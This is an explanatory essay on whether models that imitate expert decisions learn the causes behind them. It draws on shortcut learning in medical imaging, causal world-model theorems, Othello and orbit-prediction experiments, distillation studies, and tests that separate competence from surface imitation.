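These two studies describe models from 2018 and the early pandemic. They show that models can score well by using shortcuts in medical images, but not how often this affects the tools hospitals use now.

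Testing at another hospital won't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues (2020) warned in a preprint that some may work equally well in new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the possible example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, which, like the brake light, is a consequence of the expert's decision. The model would probably do well wherever doctors use the same treatment, but it might miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

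### Five tools in one radiology department

Even a model that avoids shortcuts can learn only what its labels contain. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 following managers in a US radiology department as they decided whether to adopt AI tools, including the chest tool described earlier. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 formal interviews.

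The managers picked five tools to try out, partly because their developers reported high accuracy. The scores below are AUCs, except for the brain tumor tool, where they measure how closely its outlines matched the experts':

| Tool | Task | Reported score | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor | Outline three regions of a tumor | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | Experts' outlines, checked by a specialist |
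| Bone age | Estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' estimates |
| Mammography | Find and classify breast lesions | 0.93 | Biopsies |
| Breast ultrasound | Rate how suspicious a lesion looks | 0.88 | Biopsies or diagnoses a year later |
| Chest | Identify diseases and flag urgent films | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses |

None of the tools met expectations when the department tried them. One manager complained that the brain tumor tool had included half the scalp in its outline and missed important parts of the tumor.

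The managers looked for an explanation by comparing the developers' data with their own practice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no clinical information about the patient. The mammography developers had shown radiologists only the current images, so that the radiologists and the software would have the same information. In practice, failing to look at a patient's earlier images would count as malpractice. The developers had reported that the tool beat radiologists by 0.11, but the radiologists in that comparison didn't have the earlier images they normally rely on.

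The managers then began to doubt the labels they had made for their own trials. They had compared the brain tumor tool with a senior specialist's outlines, but when they put one on a screen, they found patchy areas and disagreed about where the edges should be. The field's several standards for outlining tumors gave different results. Radiologists also use different atlases to estimate bone age, and may disagree with their own earlier readings. One manager wondered whether the department's opinions were a good way to train or test a machine at all.

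So the trials can't show how much of the disagreement came from the tools' errors. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the labels recorded experts' answers but not the know-how they use to deal with uncertainty, for example by checking earlier images or ordering another test. This explains some of what the managers found. But the brain tumor tool was also trained on cleaner images than the hospital's own, which could have caused errors even if the labels had been perfect.

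The department continued work on the three tools whose labels came only from experts' opinions. The managers thought their method of measuring brain tumors was so poor that almost any tool would help, and they hoped the bone age tool would improve another uncertain method. They could tolerate mistakes by the chest tool as long as it didn't miss urgent cases, because radiologists would still read every film. The mammography and ultrasound tools had labels based on better evidence, but the managers couldn't see a benefit that justified the risk of errors. The ultrasound tool also required radiologists to spend time drawing boxes around each lesion.

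### Finding the right cues

Developers can look for the real causes of a policy's decisions by changing its inputs and seeing what happens. Switching the brake light on and off while a person drove would show that the light had no effect on their braking. De Haan and colleagues based a method on this idea. They train one network on random selections of its inputs, so it can act as a different policy for each selection, then try out some of these policies to find which inputs help. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion selections, so the method estimates each input's contribution separately instead of trying every selection.

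On the two simulated control tasks, the method found the right inputs after a few dozen trials. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed. But it failed on the Atari games. Trying out the policies worked better because each trial ended with a score. Using those scores makes the method partly outcome-based training, which may be hard to use when a bad trial could injure someone. The method also needs inputs that separate the causes from the shortcuts. Camera images don't separate them, so the researchers had to train another network to do it.

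If developers already know the shortcut, they can try to remove it directly. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The policy is still allowed to keep the information that the previous action shares with the next one, because it needs that to predict correctly. This method used only the expert's recordings and improved performance on their simulated tasks, but it would not stop a policy from relying on a brake light or a hospital's metal tokens unless someone had identified them first.

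Experts can also point out the cues themselves. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether it should reach for the cup or a place next to the bowl. In their method, the teacher attaches a physical marker to the cup and says something like "pick up the cup". The robot uses both to learn how to filter its camera images, and no longer needs the markers after training. Dai and colleagues report that people spent less time teaching overall and that the robots coped better with new situations.

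The method assumes that teachers know which objects matter. That is reasonable for a coffee cup, but less so for a radiologist's first impression of a film. Markers can help with cues that people can point to but not describe, though not with cues they don't know they are using.

Collecting data from many hospitals makes it harder for a model to rely on one hospital's habits, but only if developers combine the data carefully. Simply pooling films from Mount Sinai and the NIH gave the model a shortcut that neither hospital's films would have provided alone. The experiment with equal pneumonia rates removed that shortcut, and the model scored about the same in Indiana as on the hospitals it was trained on.

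### Cues that experts do not use

A cue may be valid even if experts ignore it. A manager in the hospital study said that the mammography tool made more use of image texture than radiologists could. If texture helps distinguish cancers from harmless lesions, it shouldn't be removed just because a radiologist didn't use it.

Even the type of scanner can help predict pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Such patients may well be more likely to have pneumonia. But the doctor already knows the patient is too ill to move, so a tool that raises its estimate of pneumonia risk for this reason adds little. The link would also weaken if the hospital started using portable machines for healthier patients.

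Texture is a discovery rather than a shortcut if it still predicts cancer when the scanners and patients change. Biopsies can settle this better than radiologists' diagnoses. If a tool used texture to find a cancer that the radiologists had missed, the finding would count as a false alarm when judged against their diagnoses.

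## Whether predicting experts at scale forces a model to learn causes

A model can use the hospital to predict pneumonia only while the two are correlated in its training data. If developers add X-rays from hundreds of hospitals with different patients and machines, that shortcut stops working and the model has to find a better predictor. An optimist could argue that imitation works the same way. To predict an expert's next step in every case, a model would have to represent whatever the expert was responding to, because nothing else would predict the step reliably. With a large enough record, the model would then learn the expert's understanding of causes along with the decisions.

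### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a version of this argument for language models. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist can copy the results of an experiment from a notebook, but a model has to predict them.

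Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky similarly argued that someone who can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make has to understand that person very well, but need not be prone to the same mistakes. He also thought it would be surprising if a model that solved a task so different from the ones humans solve ended up thinking like a human.

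A long reply to Yudkowsky accepted his conclusion that the task has no ceiling at human level, but objected to his reasoning. The requirements for perfect prediction tell us little about what a real model will learn. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and nobody infers anything about their abilities from how hard that is. Brains and language models both have limited resources, and they do best when they use those resources where they reduce errors most. A model might predict a person's systematic errors by reproducing the process behind them, but predicting random slips would usually take too many resources to be worthwhile.

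Another participant in the discussion imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the time has not begun to break it.

A model can likewise predict an expert in most cases without being able to do so in every case. An imitator that ignored every violated expectation would still have matched 98 percent of the fire commanders' decisions. Further training would reward it only slightly for matching the other 2 percent, and it might find easier ways to lower its training loss.

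Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that language models are predictors. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or through the predicted words themselves. For example, one could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story and see what that person concludes. If the written reasoning gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from steps that people wrote down, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each approach had advantages, since models also have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

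His question matters for expertise because experts write down only some of their steps. A model that reasons by reproducing written steps can use the rule that a destroyed rib points to cancer. It gets much less help with an immediate impression that no radiologist has put into words, which it would have to work out from the images.

### When good decisions require a causal model

These arguments leave open how varied the cases must be before a model has to learn causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a theorem about this. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on both. Its regret, δ, is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy:

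δ = (expected payoff of the best policy) − (expected payoff of the agent's policy)

A causal model lists what directly causes what, and how likely each effect is given its causes, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes part of the environment. A table of correlations describes only the environment before the change. Richens and Everitt represent a change in conditions as an intervention on one or more variables, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant amount, or making one of several such changes at random. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practice under the new conditions.

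The theorem concerns agents that keep their regret low under all such interventions. In almost every environment that meets the theorem's conditions, an observer who knew the agent's decisions under each intervention could work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. For small δ, the errors in that model grow in proportion to δ, and the model is exact if the agent always acts optimally. If the agent has some regret, the observer may miss weak causal links.

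A made-up example shows how decisions can reveal this knowledge. A doctor has to predict whether a patient will develop a complication, and scores a point for being right. Normally 20 percent of patients develop it, so the best prediction is "no". Suppose the doctor learns that some outside event will cause the complication in a randomly chosen fraction q of patients. The share who develop it becomes

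q + (1 − q) × 0.2

which reaches one half when q is 0.375. A doctor who switches from "no" to "yes" at that point has revealed the figure of 20 percent without stating it. Now suppose every patient first takes a certain drug, and the doctor switches when q is about 0.17. That corresponds to a normal risk of 40 percent, so the doctor's decisions imply that the drug doubles the risk. Richens and Everitt's proof also looks for the points at which an agent changes its decision, and uses them to reconstruct the whole network of causes.

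They give the more realistic example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The doctor cannot learn about the new ward by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To judge the patients' risks accurately from the start, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that could adapt equally well would need similar knowledge, no matter how its developers trained it.

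### Why familiar cases are not enough

The theorem applies to agents that do well when conditions change in many different ways. A low penalty in behavioral cloning shows only that a model agrees with experts in the conditions under which they made their decisions, so it does not establish that the model meets the theorem's assumption.

Suppose 20 percent of the patients on a ward have an infection. Of the infected patients, 90 percent have a fever, compared with 10 percent of the others, so only about 3 percent of patients without a fever are infected. The doctors sensibly send patients without a fever home, and a model can learn to do the same from the ward's records.

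The hospital then starts giving everyone a drug that removes fever without treating infection. Nobody has a fever any more, but 20 percent of patients are still infected. A doctor who knows that infection causes fever will look for other signs of infection. A model that has learned only the ward's statistics will put everyone's risk at 3 percent and send them all home. More records from before the change would not help, because they would fit equally well if fever caused infection. In that case, removing fever would reduce the risk and 3 percent would be correct.

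Richens and Everitt make the same point about supervised learning in general. Even unlimited examples of a feature and a label are usually not enough for a model to learn which causes the other, and it needs this information to handle changes in both. They also caution that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee success, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

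Richens and Everitt's proof offers some hope for imitation. If an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's decisions under many interventions, a record of a skilled doctor's decisions under many known changes would contain much of the doctor's causal knowledge, even if the doctor never explained it. An ordinary hospital record covers only the changes that happened to occur, and often omits what changed. They expect that an agent able to handle a smaller set of changes must have learned some causal relations but not all. If so, adding data from more hospitals helps to the extent that the hospitals differ in ways that separate causes from correlations.

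The theorem also leaves out tasks, such as driving, in which the agent's decision changes the environment. Richens and Everitt think they could extend it to these tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents with long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks in which actions have consequences. A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that supports predictions about changes not yet seen. In this paper, it means the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

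The researchers consider agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that an agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance (here δ is a failure rate). An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An observer can estimate the probability of an event by offering an agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues, since a capable agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. The estimate could be off by 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, but by only 0.07 if it can handle goals with 101 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the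 probability itself, so an imperfect agent may know little about them.

Richens and colleagues tested this in a small simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered a fairly accurate world model on average.

The formula gives no limit on the error when n = 1. The researchers proved that this is a real exception by constructing a myopic agent, one that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Its choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they reveal nothing about those probabilities.

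The theorem's exception for myopic agents depends on an agent's goals, not on how its training assigns penalties. Behavioral cloning scores one action at a time, but a clone that accurately copied an expert planner would take the same far-sighted steps as the planner. Most clones fall outside the theorem because they learn only one task. An autopilot cloned from flights along a single route never has to choose between destinations, so an observer can infer little from its success about what it would do if it had to. A language model that follows many kinds of instructions is closer to the agents in the theorem.

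An agent still needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to handle new conditions. If two things always change together in the same time step, an agent can plan without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues also limit their claim to the information in an agent's policy. They do not show that the agent uses a world model to plan or that it knows anything in a deeper sense, and an intellectualist about know-how would want evidence of both.

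### A model of the Othello board

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on games of Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or any view of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves.

According to Richens and Everitt, the model developed an internal representation of the board. Neel Nanda later found a simple linear formula for reading the board from the model's internal activity. The researchers then edited this activity to change the position of a disc, and the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when that board could not have come from the training games.

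The editing is the strongest part of the evidence, because editing a representation that merely correlated with the board would not have changed the predictions in this way. The model, known as Othello-GPT, therefore shows that a network can learn something about a hidden situation from predicting sequences alone. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the model learned which moves the rules allow, not why a strong player prefers one of them. Richens and colleagues add that a representation of the current board is not yet a model of how the board changes.

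### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the laws behind the data. Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to problems Kepler's geometry could not address. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

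A transformer, the type of network used in language models, was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun to predict their next positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

To find out what the model had learned, they developed a test called the inductive bias probe. It works as follows:

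1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, such as Newton's mechanics, in which the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities describe the whole situation.
2. They make up many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that description.
3. They train a copy of the network briefly on each task and look at how it answers new cases.
4. They check whether the network gives similar answers for similar situations and different answers for different ones.

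A scientist who thinks in terms of masses and distances will use them to generalize from a few examples. The planet model didn't generalize this way, and often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

It also failed to learn the force of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time, so the task was learnable.

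Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and the networks' top predicted moves were nearly always legal (the paper gives about 90 percent in one place and nearly 100 percent in another). On the new tasks, this training made every kind except the transformer more consistent in its answers about identical boards. But all five kinds became worse at telling different boards apart.

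The networks seem to have grouped together boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the correct set of legal moves, which was all its original task required.

This does not contradict the earlier editing experiment, because a network can hold information about the board without relying on it to learn something new. But the grouping is a serious limitation for a model that imitates experts. Two patients may need the same treatment today for different reasons, and training a model to predict only the treatment does little to make it distinguish them. If a new drug later works for only one of them, a model that has grouped them together won't be able to tell which.

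### How a short memory led to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the planet model's failure partly to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, nothing in the model represented interval 3,000 as being next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Because the model represented distances poorly, it had little chance of discovering a law that depends on them.

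They gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Its errors then built up quickly as it predicted further ahead from its own output, so they added random noise to the positions during training, much as robot developers do with demonstrations. With the noise, the model predicted well, but it had learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, and still didn't represent gravity precisely.

What changed this was limiting how much of the past the model could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

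next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The model can use the two positions to calculate where the planet would go if it moved in a straight line at constant speed. To do better, the model has to supply the acceleration, which depends on gravity. A model that is given 100 earlier positions can avoid this by working out the shape of the orbit and continuing the curve.

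The researchers tested how accurately a linear formula could read each kind of quantity from the model's internal activity:

| Past positions the model sees | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So a transformer can learn Newtonian quantities from prediction alone, and the 2025 result does not show a general limit. But the models with longer memories, which learned Kepler's shallower theory, predicted orbits more accurately because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the models by prediction error would therefore have favored Kepler's theory over Newton's.

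Liu and colleagues also relied on knowing the answer. They tried a memory of two positions because Newton's equation needs only two, and they knew which quantities to look for inside the network. Every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the model did not have to learn how mass affects gravity. Being able to calculate the force from a network's activity does not prove that the network would use the force on a new problem, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that represents forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

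Developers have no equivalent of Newton's equation for working out what to hide from the model in an expert record. They would have to guess which information makes it easy for the model to predict the expert's actions without learning what the expert knows, as the brake light did for the driving policy.

### Failures, consequences and experiments

Other work suggests that the kind of data matters at least as much as the amount. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) studies simple planning problems described in STRIPS, a standard language for such problems. Each action in STRIPS has conditions that must be true before anyone can perform it, and performing it makes some facts true and others false. Unlocking a door, for instance, requires having the key.

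The transformers received sequences of actions, with no description of the situations in between, and learned to tell possible sequences from impossible ones. The researchers could then extract explicit rules from the trained networks, and an ordinary planning program used them to reach new goals from new starting points. Standard transformers did not generalize to long sequences, but rules extracted from a transformer trained on shorter sequences did. The network had apparently learned more about the domain than its predictions on long sequences suggested.

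This is good evidence that predicting actions can produce a usable world model. However, the sequences came from random wandering and included impossible actions. Experts rarely act at random or attempt things they can't do, so a record of their work would contain much less information about what each action requires.

A record can also include too much, such as the consequences of what the model is predicting. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) argues that ordinary next-word training leads transformers to rely on those consequences. Arpit tested this on an invented network of 64 quantities, each calculated from its direct causes. To add noise, he gave the sign of each result a 25 percent chance of flipping.

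Suppose a quantity's causes give it a value of 2, but its sign flips a quarter of the time, making the recorded value −2. The best prediction from the causes alone is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. But the flip affects everything later calculated from that quantity. If the model sees those later values first, it can often detect the flip and predict −2. That prediction is closer to the recorded value but further from what the causes imply.

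Something similar could happen with expert decisions. Suppose a radiologist means to tick "benign" but ticks "carcinoma" by mistake, and a clerk then books a cancer clinic. A model that sees the booking will lower its penalty by correctly predicting the mistaken tick from its consequence. Yudkowsky was right that training rewards a model for predicting human errors, but the model may predict them without understanding the film or the radiologist.

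Arpit proved that in his setup the best predictor with access to effects has a lower training error than one without them, but is worse at recovering the values that the causes imply. His experiments gave the same result. Always presenting causes before their effects did not solve the problem, because the model never learned to ignore effects and did badly when they appeared. Wider networks and more data mainly helped when few or no effects were present. Performance improved much more when Arpit trained the model to give the same prediction whether or not the effects came first, but in ordinary text nobody can label every cause and effect in advance. The networks were small, with 5 to 85 million parameters, and the data was designed to expose the problem, so its size in large language models is unknown.

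Records of experiments are more promising. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who first changed things to find out what caused what, then used the answer to reach a goal. The agents learned this strategy purely by imitation, and when they faced causal relationships that had not occurred in training, they ran experiments of their own and acted on the results.

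The agents could copy that strategy because the record included the experiments as well as the final decisions. They could also intervene after training, so they did not need to know the new causes in advance. A medical record that includes the tests a doctor ordered and how the doctor responded to the results would offer something similar, but an image paired with a label would not.

### Unfamiliar games and the source of the skill

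The networks in the orbit and Othello experiments learned only by prediction, so their results bear on imitation, but the networks are tiny by current standards. Perhaps a model trained on far more varied data would have to learn causes. If so, the most capable models should do well on tasks unlike anything in their training.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. They come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time of release scored about 0.5 percent. We can infer little from that score about models released since then.

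A high score would be evidence against any claim that the system can only repeat what it has seen. To do well, a system has to find out how each new environment responds to its actions, which is close to what the theorems of Richens and his coauthors require. Those theorems apply to any sufficiently capable agent, regardless of its training, so they could support the view that a high-scoring system has some kind of world model.

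Even a high score would not show that the ability came from predicting human text, because today's language models also go through outcome-based training. In that training, a model tries actions, observes their effects and has to recover from its own mistakes, which gives it evidence about causes that a fixed record of expert decisions often lacks. A model may learn to explore from this training even if imitation alone would never have taught it to.

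Imitation could still have supplied most of the knowledge the model uses. Human writing contains many descriptions of experiments, games and failed attempts, and outcome-based training may mainly teach a model when to use what it learned from them. Testing the model before outcome-based training could help show how much each kind of training contributed, although a low score might only mean that the earlier version was bad at following the test's format.

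## Tests that separate competence from surface imitation

By early 2023, several groups had trained small, freely available language models on answers from ChatGPT, which is ordinary imitation with another model as the expert. Some claimed that their copies nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by further training existing models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

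About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which came from ChatGPT. They rated about 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests with known right answers gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Further training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
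|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The copies trained on general conversations had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81 percent. In one example, a copy answered a question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so using it as the judge did not help.

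Imitation did improve factual accuracy when the examples covered the kind of question on the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on text, and a modest amount of imitation mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge.

### Copying worked reasoning

Developers now often train small models on a larger model's worked reasoning as well as its answers, a method called reasoning distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that this has improved small models, but that a correct solution from a stronger model does not always suit the smaller one. To measure the fit, the researchers show the small model the first part of a correct solution and count how often it can finish the rest.

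In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained directly on expert solutions got some of the highest scores on the training problems but did worse on new tests, because they had picked up shortcuts from the way experts present solutions. A method designed to discourage these shortcuts scored lower on the training problems and higher on unfamiliar ones, so judging by training scores alone would have meant choosing the weaker model.

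*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models tracked human difficulty across problems. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For the student models, it averaged 0.53 before distillation and 0.34 after. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the sources of distilled models' reasoning and offers evidence for why distillation nevertheless helps in new settings. Distillation can therefore transfer more than style, but a test has to differ from the training problems to show how much.

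### Auditing the experts

Before testing a model, developers can check whether its experts used information that the record leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. Let X be what the record contains about a case, Ŷ the expert's decision and Y the outcome. If experts use nothing beyond X, then

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that, among cases with the same X, knowing the decision does not help to predict the outcome.

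The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. X was the nine facts in a standard risk score, such as pulse and hemoglobin. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient. The record also showed who later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days or had to return after being sent home. The audit works as follows:

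1. Pair up patients whose nine entries are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting record, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
4. Check how often a shuffled record has as few mistakes as the real one. If this almost never happens, the doctors were telling apart patients who look the same in the record.

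Among 1,000 identical pairs of patients, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, where both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, the swap would be equally likely to add or remove mistakes in each of the 44 pairs it affected, so a result this lopsided would be extremely unlikely.

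The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than the score. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have caught 98 percent of those who had a bad outcome and sent home 33 percent of the others. The doctors caught 99 percent and sent home 24 percent. As with Goldberg's clinicians, a formula can be more accurate than experts who still have information the formula leaves out.

The audit doesn't identify the extra information. A doctor might have asked about blood thinners, which the score ignores, but the data can't confirm this. A fuller record might also contain whatever the doctors used. A negative result from a small sample would be weak evidence, since the audit was inconclusive with only 100 pairs. The method also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advising, where decisions are meant to affect the outcome.

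No two X-rays are identical, so the original method doesn't work for images. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead grouped films that a set of models could not distinguish. They tested eight leading models from a public competition on 500 chest films, looking for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct diagnosis and compared the models with the readings of three others.

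Overall, the three radiologists did about as well as the eight models. But on 148 films, all eight models reported a collapse. The published percentages imply that 106 of these diagnoses were right and 42 were wrong. The radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42, but missed 17, 29 and 7 of the real cases. None of them was much more accurate than the models on these films, and one was less accurate. But their readings helped distinguish patients with a collapse from those without, which the models' unanimous answer could not do. The radiologists saw only the films, so the information the models missed was in the images. However, the diagnoses were checked against other radiologists' opinions, so the study can't show whether radiologists as a group shared a mistake.

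### Changing one cue

Testers can find out what a model relies on by changing one cue in a case and holding the rest fixed. Nisbett and Bellows did this with people by varying single details in a job applicant's file. A full test includes both changes that should alter the decision and changes that should not. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues asked the creators of language datasets to edit their own test questions slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. Models did considerably worse on the edited questions than on the originals, although the subject matter was almost the same.

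A model that passes a test in which one cue is changed responds correctly to that cue in the cases tested, but it may still depend on another cue that the test left unchanged. Removing a cue can also fail to show that a model relies on it. If a model can reach a diagnosis from either the lung tissue or a hospital's metal token, removing the token may change nothing, even though the model would rely on it when the tissue is unclear. Images are also difficult to edit cleanly, because removing an object can leave traces that the model detects.

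### Starting off course

For a model that acts repeatedly, testers can start it in a bad position and measure whether it recovers. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) proposes a precise version of this test for a driving simulator. The policy learned from about 3.3 hours of driving, mostly by the simulator's autopilot. Kieto watched it drive for hours without a collision and saw it return to the road after large deviations, but did not measure these recoveries systematically.

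In the proposed test, the car would start 1, 2 or 3 meters to either side of the lane's center, pointing straight ahead or turned 15 or 30 degrees to the left or right. The car would count as having recovered if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it got within half a meter of the center and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and then stayed there for one second. Kieto has not yet run the test.

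The test would measure how well the policy recovers from starting errors, which a score on the expert's record can't do. The demonstrations began up to 25 centimeters and 3 degrees off, and the test's largest starting errors are at least ten times that. But the policy could succeed just by steering towards a series of points it receives along the center of the lane, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. Kieto suggests removing those points, and also comparing policies trained with and without starting errors. The roads had no other traffic, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the policy responds to a pedestrian.

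### Planted anomalies and credit for abstaining

Testers can also hide strange cases among ordinary ones and let the model decline to answer. The scoring has to make declining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

so it should answer only when p is above 0.75. On a test that gives no credit for abstaining and no penalty for mistakes, it should always guess.

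Testers also need to count false alarms on the ordinary cases, since a model that always abstains would catch every anomaly. A good result shows that the model can detect the kinds of anomaly the testers planted. It doesn't show that the model can identify what is wrong, though the fire captain also ordered his men out without knowing what was wrong.

Abstaining can also be a copied habit. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to avoid toxic answers much as it did. A model might similarly learn the phrases experts use when they are unsure, or the topics on which they usually decline, without detecting anything unusual in the case. The test should therefore use kinds of anomalies that the experts in the record never encountered. Copying can also encourage guessing. If experts answer confidently because they know something the model doesn't, training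 on their answers teaches it to sound just as confident.

### Explaining a concept and then applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognize one. A few well-chosen questions, together called a keystone, can therefore rule those misunderstandings out. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

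"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models first had to define each concept, and 94.2 percent of their definitions were correct. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether examples fit it, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models got 40 percent of the production and editing tasks wrong. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, while guessing would have misclassified half.

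In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, whose answers conflicted only 2 percent of the time even though it got 52 percent of the edits wrong. DeepSeek-R1's errors look more like consistent misunderstandings.

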